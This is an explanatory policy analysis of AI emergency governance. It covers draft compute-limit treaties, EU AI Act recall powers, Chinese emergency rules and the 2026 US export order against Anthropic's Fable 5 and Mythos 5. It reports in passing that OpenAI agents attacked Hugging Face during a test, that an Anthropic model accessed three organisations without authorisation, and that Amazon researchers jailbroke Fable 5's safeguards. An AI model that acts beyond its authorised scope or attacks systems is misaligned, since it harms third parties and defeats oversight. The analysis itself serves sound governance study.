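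Under this timetable, a 30-day emergency pause that began on the day the agreement took effect would end three months before the first chip registers were due. Scher and colleagues mention a faster alternative, in which states would declare sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents within ten days and smaller ones later. That would cover the largest runs but could miss the one in the example. An emergency pause that outsiders can check therefore needs inspectors and chip registers already in place, which means building much of the permanent system first.

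### What computation limits miss

Small training runs produce more capable models as methods improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, the developer in the example could match its planned model with a permitted run of 10²⁴ FLOP after about 18 months, and with a run of 10²² FLOP, without seeking approval, in less than six years. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed roughly sevenfold on its own.

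The draft therefore also restricts research. The agency would ban or monitor work on better general training methods, ways to spread training across many small sites, and improvements to AI chips. Research on specific uses such as drug discovery could continue. Each government would need its own agency to keep in touch with researchers and punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do restricted work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical researchers, so they think it is feasible to keep track of many of them.

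This is the most intrusive part of the agreement and probably the hardest to check. Its drafters concede that a few people with ordinary computers can work on a new idea, and monitoring data centres would not detect them. This part would also raise constitutional questions in the US. The drafters cite as precedent the American rule that makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone creates it, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether that rule is compatible with free speech.

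Limits on training also leave people free to use finished models. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test, so a pause on training alone would not have stopped them. A permanent limit adopted years earlier might have, if training the models had required more computation than it allowed.

Scher and colleagues chose not to control the use of models because this would require much more invasive monitoring, and because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to speed up AI research much by themselves. They wanted to halt training before that changed. This reasoning weakens the longer governments wait, since a later agreement would have to deal with whatever models existed by then.

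No treaty can undo work that developers have already done, or recall open-weight models and stolen weights. The limit on further training would make large improvements to these models illegal, but users could still find better ways to prompt them without any training. The draft provides for regular tests so that the agency can detect such gains, but the agency could do little about them except tighten the limits on new work.

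### Pressure on states that stay out

A treaty binds only the states that join it, but its members can agree on how to treat everyone else. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, restricting chip sales to outsiders would be a planned duty shared by all members, unlike the travel bans of 2020, which individual governments imposed as a reaction. Members could not sell AI chips or the equipment for making them to a non-member without the agency's authorisation, which the agency would normally refuse. Chip sales between members would normally go ahead.

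The embargo is also meant to attract new members, since a country that joined could buy chips and use them under supervision. A non-member could still rent computing power in a member state, where inspectors would monitor its use. If that proved too generous, members could cut off its access to rented chips and to AI models hosted abroad. These measures would work best against countries that depend entirely on imports. China is starting to build its own chip industry, which is one reason the draft would achieve little without Chinese membership.

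If trade pressure failed, the draft would let members sabotage a project by hacking it, seize its chips or destroy a data centre in a military strike. These "protective actions" would have to be necessary and proportionate. Except in an emergency, members would first have to try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. The attacking state would publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping, and other members would promise not to retaliate.

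The trigger is alarmingly broad because the draft presumes that any unauthorised run above its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. If the developer in the example were based in a country that had never signed, its mid-sized run would fall under that presumption. The Executive Council would review an attack afterwards, but the US or China could block any finding against itself.

The legal basis is also weak. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack, and training a model is hard to describe as one. Members could give up their own right to retaliate but not the rights of a country outside the agreement, and the Charter prevails over other treaties where they conflict. The drafters reply that states already act this way, citing the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. They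 think an explicit rule would deter more and limit abuse better than an unspoken threat. That may be true between members, but it does not make a strike on a non-member lawful.

### The case against advance consent

The loss of sovereignty would be severe and uneven. The US and China could amend the draft agreement by themselves, and their amendments would bind every member. Other members, such as France or Barbados, could make suggestions and attend the review conferences. They could leave with 12 months' notice, but they would first have to hand over or disable their large chip clusters, and they could still be attacked afterwards if they resumed the prohibited work.

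Scher and colleagues argue that the small council is practical because no agreement would work without those two countries and a larger body would be slower to adapt. The World Internet Conference paper argues instead for putting the UN at the centre, because 118 of its 193 members had no part in any of seven major initiatives on AI governance. That would be fairer to small states, but it would not make the US any more likely to accept a halt.

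The US and China would also give up a great deal. Each would let the other's inspectors into its data centres. The agency could ask for copies of any model trained under its supervision, and one article requires it to pass everything it receives to both governments. Another article denies members access to models they did not train. Negotiators would have to resolve this contradiction first, given how reluctant China is to let inspectors near its models' weights. Scher and colleagues propose lighter checks for sensitive military and intelligence sites. They accept that governments could misuse some of these powers, but argue that the present course is more dangerous for freedom because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of superintelligence.

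False alarms are a different problem under each proposal. A permanent ban does not depend on an alarm, so the risk is that the theory of danger behind it is wrong and the world gives up useful technology for decades. Scher and colleagues answer that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify that loss, and that people would keep the models they already have. This is persuasive only to someone who thinks the chance of extinction is roughly that high, and experts disagree widely about it.

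Under the conditional treaty, a mistaken test could stop a harmless project or let a dangerous one continue. Small changes in the wording of a question can alter a model's score, and Britain's AI institute has warned that such tests cannot certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues respond by combining audits of the model with audits of the company. They also discuss safety cases, in which a developer must argue from several kinds of evidence that its risks stay below a set level. These checks should reduce errors, but an emergency might not leave time for them. The World Internet Conference paper calls in general terms for transparent decisions and binding arbitration, but sets no test for telling a false alarm from a real one.

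A binding halt could also reward cheating, since a country with a hidden data centre would gain ground on those that obeyed. Scholefield and colleagues argue that the global supply chain for chips makes international checks necessary, and that without cooperation, competing states would neglect safety anyway. The World Internet Conference paper proposes rating each country's compliance and linking the result to its international reputation, which seems a weak deterrent to a government that believes it is about to win a race.

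Scher and colleagues rely on inspections, informers and the threat of force. They considered destroying existing chips, so that a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to catch up, but decided to keep the chips because of the benefits of using them. They do not claim that their safeguards would always hold. If leaders suspected a secret project, they might have to choose between trusting the agreement and abandoning it to build superintelligence themselves.

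The more immediate obstacle is that the US and China do not want such an agreement, as Scher and colleagues admit. They therefore sketch a gradual route that starts with a joint declaration and limited disclosures about chips. Next, the two governments would notify each other before major training runs and deployments. Notification would not halt any runs, but in an emergency each government would at least know which of the other's runs to ask about.

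## Standing powers in the EU and China to restrict a model

The EU and China can each use existing law, without a treaty, to stop a company from offering an AI model to people on their territory. If an international body recommended suspending a model, either could therefore order the suspension within its territory. The EU's powers are newer and more precise than China's, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. Neither the EU nor China can order a company to stop training a model in another country.

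### From an incident report to a recall

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. A provider is the company that develops a model and puts it on the market. These providers must address dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The AI Office, a unit of the European Commission, supervises them.

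The process normally starts with the company, which must report a serious incident to the AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, adds deadlines. Signatories have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), which compares Chinese and European rules. If the five days had run from 20 July, when OpenAI discovered its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack, the report would have been due on 25 July, four days after OpenAI told the public.

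The Act's scientific panel of 60 independent experts can also issue a warning. Under Article 90, the panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete and identifiable risk in the EU. An alert needs the support of a simple majority of the panel's members, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), so at least 31 must vote for it. An alert is the closest thing in EU law to a declaration of an AI emergency. It allows the Commission to use its powers but, like a declaration, does not oblige it to.

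The Commission can then demand documents under Article 91, if it needs them to check whether the provider is complying with the Act. If the answers are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92, after consulting a board of member states. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure, which covers access to source code, model weights and the servers that host the model. The Commission can ask for as much access as the provider's employees have, and can make the provider switch off logs that would record what the evaluators looked at.

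Wilkinson and colleagues doubted that governments had the legal authority to do this. The EU has the authority but may not yet have the practical ability. In November 2026 the AI Office was still asking outside experts how to carry out "embedded" evaluations, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants* for a workshop on the subject.

The Commission's most important power in an emergency is in Article 93, which lets it request that a provider comply with certain duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before requesting mitigation, it needs an evaluation that raised a "serious and substantiated concern". For a recall, which is more drastic, the text requires only that the measure be necessary and appropriate. A court would probably still expect strong evidence, since EU law requires measures to be proportionate.

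A provider that ignores the Commission's request risks a fine under Article 101 of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the request is more than a recommendation. For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, the fine could be up to €900 million. Some companies might still prefer to pay, because a developer that earns a fifth of its revenue in Europe could lose more by withdrawing its best model for a year, and the Commission cannot switch the model off itself.

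The 2026 regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It can do this in urgent cases where there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission must also find that the provider has broken the Act, but this finding need only be prima facie, meaning that it looks justified on a first examination.

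| Step | What the Commission or panel must show | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Alert from the scientific panel | Reason to suspect a concrete, identifiable risk in the EU | No limit |
| Request for information | The information is necessary to check compliance | The Commission sets a deadline in each request |
| Evaluation of the model | Earlier answers are insufficient, or there is a systemic risk to investigate | The Commission sets a deadline for giving access, but not for finishing |
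| Mitigation | An evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern | No fixed period |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | The measure is necessary and appropriate | No fixed period |
| Interim measures | Urgency, a risk of serious damage and a prima facie breach | No minimum notice and no maximum length |
| Fine | An intentional or negligent breach | At least 21 days for the provider to answer, and generally five years to impose the fine |

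The interim power may be legally vulnerable. It appears in a regulation that the Commission adopted by itself to settle procedural details. The European Parliament and member states adopted the Act, which lets the Commission "request" restrictions. A company could argue that the Commission cannot turn this into a power to order them. Nobody has tested that argument in court.

### What a UN declaration could prove

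These provisions do not prevent the Commission from relying on a finding by the UN or a foreign government. The scientific panel's alerts may contain any information the panel considers relevant, including material it gathered on its own initiative. EU courts generally accept any relevant evidence and then decide how much weight to give it. A declaration could therefore help start the process, but it probably could not justify an order by itself.

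Suppose a UN body declared an emergency because criminals were using a hosted American model to attack hospitals, and recommended that governments suspend the model for 30 days. The declaration would be good evidence of urgency. It would be weaker evidence of a risk in the EU if all the hospitals were in Asia, although an online service can cause the same harm anywhere. It would provide little evidence on whether the provider had broken EU law. The Commission must show such a breach, at least provisionally, before it can order interim measures.

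Providers must assess and reduce systemic risks, so an emergency would often give the Commission some reason to suspect that the provider had failed to do so. But a skilled attacker might have defeated good safeguards. The Commission would then have to use its ordinary power to request a restriction, and the company could refuse and contest the fine later.

The declaration would be much more useful if the body published the logs and test results behind it. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must give the company the documents mentioned in its preliminary findings, with business secrets removed. It can withhold a document only in exceptional circumstances. The Commission might therefore find it awkward to use secret intelligence that had persuaded diplomats in New York.

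### The Commission's record since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Mätzler represents providers before the AI Office and 29 August was a Saturday. One set covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models on the market. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

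The AI Office called each of these a "Simple request for information". They were apparently binding despite the name, because Article 91 obliges providers of general-purpose models to supply what the Commission asks for. In some other parts of the Act, a company may decline to answer a simple request.

On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists asking about OpenAI's agents that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, it was new for the Commission to publicly raise a recall over particular incidents. Its next steps were milder. In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*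 (Euronews, 2026) linked the requests to the attack on Hugging Face and to an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three organisations.

Virkkunen's later account suggests that the August questions were more general. In Lisbon on 9 November she said that those questions had gone to all the leading companies, which had replied, and that the AI Office was analysing the answers. The Commission sent specific questions about incidents to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. That was more than fifteen weeks after OpenAI had admitted responsibility for the attack. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since.

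ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported that the companies had been filing incident reports, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. Virkkunen said this was because companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing, as was the case with OpenAI in July.

By early December, the Commission had apparently taken no stronger action, and it had announced no model evaluation, restriction or fine under these powers. Virkkunen said information requests are always the first step and investigations a possible next one. An open letter summarised by Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, urged EU leaders to support the whole range of measures, up to removing models from the market. Its signatories also wanted the EU to be able to check companies' claims about their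 models. Four months is a short time for a new regulator, but this record does not show that it could act within days.

There is also a serious dispute over whether the Act covers the July attack. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI's agents were in a test. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reported a Commission official's argument that the Act does not apply during a test but does if the model escapes and affects the EU market. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers contest this reading.

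The Commission's reading better fits the law's purpose, since an escaped agent can do as much harm as a product, but the companies' reading may better fit the text. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale, which helps the Commission's case. The research model mainly responsible was not, so a recall would have had no effect on it.

Political pressure may make the Commission cautious too. After it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Withdrawing a leading American model would probably provoke at least as much anger. A UN recommendation might help more against this pressure than in court, because the Commission could present its order as part of an international response.

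### AI in China's emergency plans

China's leaders have made AI part of national emergency planning. Zhang and colleagues report that the National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area that needs mass monitoring and prevention. Two months later, President Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI.

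The more detailed document is a set of guidelines for generative AI services that TC260, a national standards committee, issued in September 2025. It sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommends automated monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. It follows the four phases of China's general emergency law (prevention, early warning, response and recovery) and recommends that companies review their conduct after an incident. But it is guidance for companies and does not itself give officials the power to shut down a model.

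China's power to restrict a model comes from ordinary regulation. Under rules in force since August 2023, providers of AI services that could influence public opinion must register with regulators and pass a security assessment before release. If a provider breaks the rules and refuses to correct the problem, or if the case is serious, the authorities can order it to suspend the service. They can also have foreign services blocked for breaking the rules. The Cybersecurity Law also lets the government temporarily restrict network communications in a particular area during a major security incident, with approval from the State Council, China's cabinet. That might slow an attack, but it would cut off hospitals and banks along with the AI system.

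In early 2026, Chinese regulators acted quickly to limit the use of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that had spread through the country's technology companies and local governments. China's national cybersecurity response centre warned that the agent might misunderstand instructions and delete emails or important business data, and central regulators soon restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned enterprises. This is only modest evidence of emergency powers, because the authorities were mostly telling organisations under their own control what software to use.

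China's general emergency law divides emergencies into natural disasters, accidents, public health events and social security incidents. An AI emergency could fall under several of these or none, and the choice would affect which officials take charge. It is also unclear what evidence would place an AI incident in the highest tier, or whether officials could order a developer to stop training. The 2023 rules do not apply to research and development that a company has not offered to the public.

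Zhang and colleagues argue that existing measures mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems, and that preparation for catastrophes remains underdeveloped. They want regulators to test models for dangerous capabilities before registration, and developers to decide in advance what they will do if a model reaches a dangerous threshold. The possible responses they list include suspending both public and internal access to a critically dangerous model. Including internal access is important because the suspension would then cover a research model like the one that attacked Hugging Face. Chinese law does not yet clearly require what they propose.

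### Speed, scrutiny and reach

China could probably turn a recommendation into an order faster than the EU. Its regulators already know the registered providers and can refuse to approve their next product, and most companies will comply without the regulators having to prove a breach to an independent court. The EU could in principle act as quickly by using interim measures, but its officials would still have to write a decision that could survive a legal challenge, and they have never written one for a model.

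Outsiders can follow the EU's process much more easily than China's. The Act and the procedural regulation are public, and companies know in advance what the Commission must show, but the Commission did not name the companies that received its August requests. China's guidelines are also public, but the restrictions on OpenClaw became known largely through news reports based on unnamed sources. An international body that recommended a suspension might never learn whether Chinese officials had ordered one.

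Judicial review differs even more. A provider can ask the EU's courts to annul a Commission decision and to suspend it while the case continues. This protects companies against false alarms, but a judge could also let a dangerous model return to the market for several months. Chinese companies can also sue government agencies, but the courts are under the Communist Party's leadership, and a developer that needs the regulator's approval has little reason to sue.

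The EU and China both regulate foreign companies that offer services in their territory. The Commission can base fines on worldwide turnover, which gives it some influence over decisions made in California. Chinese regulators have less influence there because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in mainland China. An EU or Chinese order to withdraw a model does not require the company to withdraw it elsewhere, whereas the US order of June 2026 had worldwide effect. Neither the EU nor China can send inspectors to an American data centre or order a company to stop a training run there.

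The EU might achieve something similar by agreement. If a provider in talks with the AI Office offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding. OpenAI has already promised to train its frontier models without live internet access. If it repeated that promise to the Commission, the EU could perhaps enforce a rule about training in the US that it could not have imposed on its own, though it would still need a way to check compliance.

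Most other countries have fewer laws they could use to restrict a model. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Emergency response and cross-border information sharing were also especially weak. Many governments would therefore have no clear way to act on a recommendation to suspend a model.

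### Models that nobody can recall

All of these powers work best against a hosted model, whose owner can block European or Chinese customers while still serving others. They can do much less about an open-weight model once people have downloaded the files.

The AI Act defines recalling an AI system as a measure that aims to get it back or disable its use, but recalling an open-weight model might not achieve this. If the Commission requested such a recall, the provider could remove the files from its own pages, stop publishing updates and ask users to delete their copies. Hospitals and banks would probably comply but a criminal group would not, so the recall might take the model away from defenders while leaving it with attackers.

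Article 93 also applies only to providers, so an international body should address its recommendation to the websites that store copies of the model and the cloud companies that run them as well. It could circulate digital fingerprints of the dangerous files to help websites find exact copies. This would slow the model's spread but not end it, because even a small change to a file alters its fingerprint. Governments could also tell their own agencies not to use the model, as China did with OpenClaw.

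An order restricting an open-weight model is most useful before the developer publishes the weights. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but companies could contest this by citing the exemption for testing and development. This uncertainty is tolerable for a hosted model, since the Commission can act on the day the model goes on sale, but that may be too late for an open-weight model.

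China's registration system comes closer to a check before release, but it covers only services for the public in mainland China, and it is unclear whether a company that uploads a model for anyone to download is offering such a service. Companies such as DeepSeek publish open-weight models that people use around the world. If one of those models proved dangerous, Beijing could stop the developer from offering it as a service in China and from publishing the next version, but it could not retrieve the copies already running in Europe or the US.

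## The US order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreigners access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so within about three hours it switched both models off for everyone. This is the clearest case so far of a binding deployment restriction with worldwide effect. The US imposed it under its own law, without an international declaration and apparently without warning other governments.

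### Eighteen days in June

Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June, are the same model with different safeguards. Mythos 5, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, went only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that use it to repair their own systems. Fable 5 went to the public with separate programs, called classifiers, that blocked most requests that looked like hacking. The government had helped test Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release, according to a person close to the company quoted by Reuters in the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

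Two days later Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned senior officials about Fable 5. Amazon's researchers had jailbroken the model, using a series of prompts to get information about cyberattacks that its safeguards should have withheld. It is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative or at the White House's request (Nolan, 2026, *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's model*). Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, so it had no obvious interest in exaggerating the problem.

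On Friday 12 June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued with officials in several calls. In a letter that arrived at 5.21 that afternoon, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, told the company to obtain a licence before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Breaking Defense (2026) that he was using the model at five o'clock and found it offline at eight.

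Anthropic took both models offline for everyone, although the letter did not require it to cut off Americans. The company explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its older models stayed available. Lutnick may have wanted the models offline for everyone. According to a reporter's post on the site Backlist, Amodei objected that the ban meant the model could not stay available at all, and Lutnick answered, "That's the point." That post is the only source for the exchange, so it is weak evidence of what Lutnick intended.

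Senior technical staff from Anthropic flew to Washington that weekend, and talks continued almost daily. Amodei took a hands-off role, which reduced friction, while his co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick, according to Fortune (2026). On 26 June a second letter allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to organisations named in an annex, including their foreign employees. The list covered more than 100 American companies and agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Fable 5 stayed offline for another four days, although it had more safeguards than Mythos 5. That makes sense if the government trusted the listed users more than the safeguards. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

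The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look actively for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier which, by its own measurements, blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also interrupts harmless programming work more often. Bove (2026) called the outcome "a fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

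### How one letter could bind a company

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of civilian goods, software and technology that could also serve military or intelligence purposes. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the detailed rules, called the Export Administration Regulations. The bureau usually acts by publishing a rule. It can act faster by privately notifying one company, in an "is informed" letter, that particular exports need a licence. The letter takes effect without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* explains that Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China.

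The order to Anthropic worked in four steps.

1. Lutnick informed the company that both models now needed a licence. He cited a section of the 2018 Act on interim controls for emerging technologies that are essential to national security. He also cited a regulation that allows a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.
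2. The requirement covered exports in the ordinary sense, such as sending a model out of the US or from one foreign country to another.
3. It also covered "deemed exports". If someone in the US releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person, the regulations treat this as an export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. An engineer in California who shows a controlled design to an Indian colleague on a work visa has, in law, exported it to India. The idea is that people can carry knowledge home.
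4. Anthropic could apply for individual licences through the bureau's website. For a product that the company described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, this was no practical way to keep the service running.

The legal definition of a foreign person excludes permanent residents of the US. The ban therefore covered an Anthropic researcher on a work visa but not a French citizen with a green card, which makes it slightly narrower than most news reports suggested. But the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that a customer whose sales software automatically sends questions to Fable 5 might be exporting the model whenever a foreign employee uses that software.

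The government did not publish the order, so early writers had to guess at its legal basis, and their accounts differ. Just Security, for example, expected it to rest on powers concerning weapons of mass destruction. Reuters saw a copy on 15 June and Bloomberg published the letter the next day, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. That essay and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) both name the two provisions given above, so Lutnick almost certainly cited them. Lawyers disagree about whether those provisions allowed the order.

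### Whether using a model is an export

When someone in London asks Fable 5 a question, the model runs on a server, which sends only the answer to London. Lawyers have suggested three things that might count as the export.

| What counts as the export | Who would need a licence to receive it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign staff who work directly with the weights | Ordinary users never receive them |
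| Dangerous answers, such as working attack code | Foreign users who obtain such answers | Most answers are harmless, so this does not easily justify a total ban |
| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user | Commerce has long treated remote use of software as a service, outside export controls |

Rozenshtein (2026) argues in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that weights fit the law best because they are the technology itself. But a control on weights would not have affected the public service, and it would have kept some of the company's own researchers from the model they were supposed to fix. A cleverer argument is that the models' answers could count as technology, because the regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, which can include hacking tools. However, Lutnick's letter named the models and did not identify any dangerous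 category of answer.

He needed the third reading, which is the weakest. Harvard Law Review calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat a model's reply as a release of the model's technology. The bureau explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology does not alone count as a release, because it reveals nothing about how the technology works. The bureau had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and Mayer Brown notes that those opinions were still on the bureau's website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the House thought existing law did not cover remote access, although legislators also pass bills to remove doubt.

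The government's best reply concerns distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese developers do this. If enough questions can extract a model's abilities, giving someone access begins to look like slowly transferring the technology. But the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. It is hard to see why the rule should treat AI models differently from ordinary software because their abilities can be extracted.

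The order also covered far more people than the stated danger involved. The regulation on military intelligence concerns a limited set of countries, while the letter covered every foreigner in the world. Cutting off German hospitals is hard to justify even if, as officials could argue, a Chinese agency can open an account through a front company in Germany. That risk is a good reason to check German customers carefully.

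The procedure behind the order is also in dispute. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, sets out twelve questions that two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick on 18 June. They asked whether his department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the Act requires before it identifies an emerging technology. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, because "is informed" letters follow a different process from licences. His answer may be enough for the military intelligence ground, but it does not obviously settle the question about emerging technology, because the Act itself requires that process.

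Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a court to strike the order down. The government withdrew the order a week later, so the court may well have nothing left to decide. Rozenshtein, writing before the text of the letter was public, found the legal authority plausible. Harvard Law Review, which had read the text, called it "novel and uncertain". Harvard Law Review's judgement seems closer to the truth for ordinary users, although the government would have a stronger case for the weights. The legal doubt made no practical difference in June, because a company that faces criminal penalties obeys an order before contesting it. The order bound Anthropic for eighteen days without any court confirming that it was lawful.

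The same letter would probably not work against an open-weight model. The regulations exempt software that its developer has already made widely available. According to Harvard Law Review, even Anthropic, whose models run only as a service, could plausibly have relied on this exemption. The developer of an open-weight model would have a much stronger claim to it.

### How serious the jailbreak was

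The letter's stated reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, gave a more specific reason. He wrote that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found a jailbreak serious enough to make a cyber weapon operable. He said the administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House’s export controls on Anthropic*. Kessler later denied that a phone call had prompted the order and told Congress that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk.

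Semafor also reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak. The evidence is not public, and Anthropic says nobody in the government raised this suspicion with the company. Separately, officials worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to a partner too closely linked to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company.

Anthropic disputed both the danger and the procedure. It complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular piece of code and fix the flaws. It considered these flaws minor and already known, and said other public models could find them. A source familiar with the company told Nolan that Anthropic had 90 minutes to withdraw Fable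 5 and had received no earlier warning of a national security threat. This is hard to reconcile with hours of begging, but both accounts could be partly true if officials discussed a jailbreak for most of the day and mentioned national security only at the end.

On 30 June Anthropic gave an account somewhat less favourable to itself than its earlier one, acknowledging that in one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. It said it had since given the same task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them produced the same demonstration. If these results are right, the order kept foreigners from an ability they could get from a Chinese company. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and was a party to the dispute.

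PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos* reports that more than 120 security and technology professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* reports that a security researcher who had reviewed Amazon's findings thought its staff had asked only what "normal defenders would ask AI". The Washington think tank CEPA argued that if the government had secret evidence of a serious risk, it should have released some of it.

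The two sides were partly arguing about different things. Anthropic was describing what had got past Fable 5's safeguards, which seems to have been modest, while officials were worried about what the safeguards were blocking. Anthropic claims that Mythos 5 is better at exploiting software than any other model and nearly every human expert, and a complete failure of Fable 5's safeguards would have given the public that ability. Amazon's technique did not show such a failure, but an official who heard about it on a Thursday could not rule out that a broader technique would follow.

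Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, describes two standards that a government could apply. Under the first, it restricts a model only if the model adds materially to what an adversary can already do with other tools. Under the second, it can restrict any model that has a dangerous ability. The second standard is easier to administer because officials need not know what every other model can do, and it accounts for the fact that nobody can take back an ability once it has spread. However, it could cover almost every frontier model. Anthropic's defence works only under the first standard, and the government has not published which standard it used.

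For the first few days, the cautious approach is easy to defend. Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* describes it as stopping the export first and settling the technical merits later. OpenAI's later 30-minute rule for its own agents follows the same logic but stops only the activity that raised the alarm. The June order stopped every use of Fable 5, from medical questions to translation, for more than two weeks.

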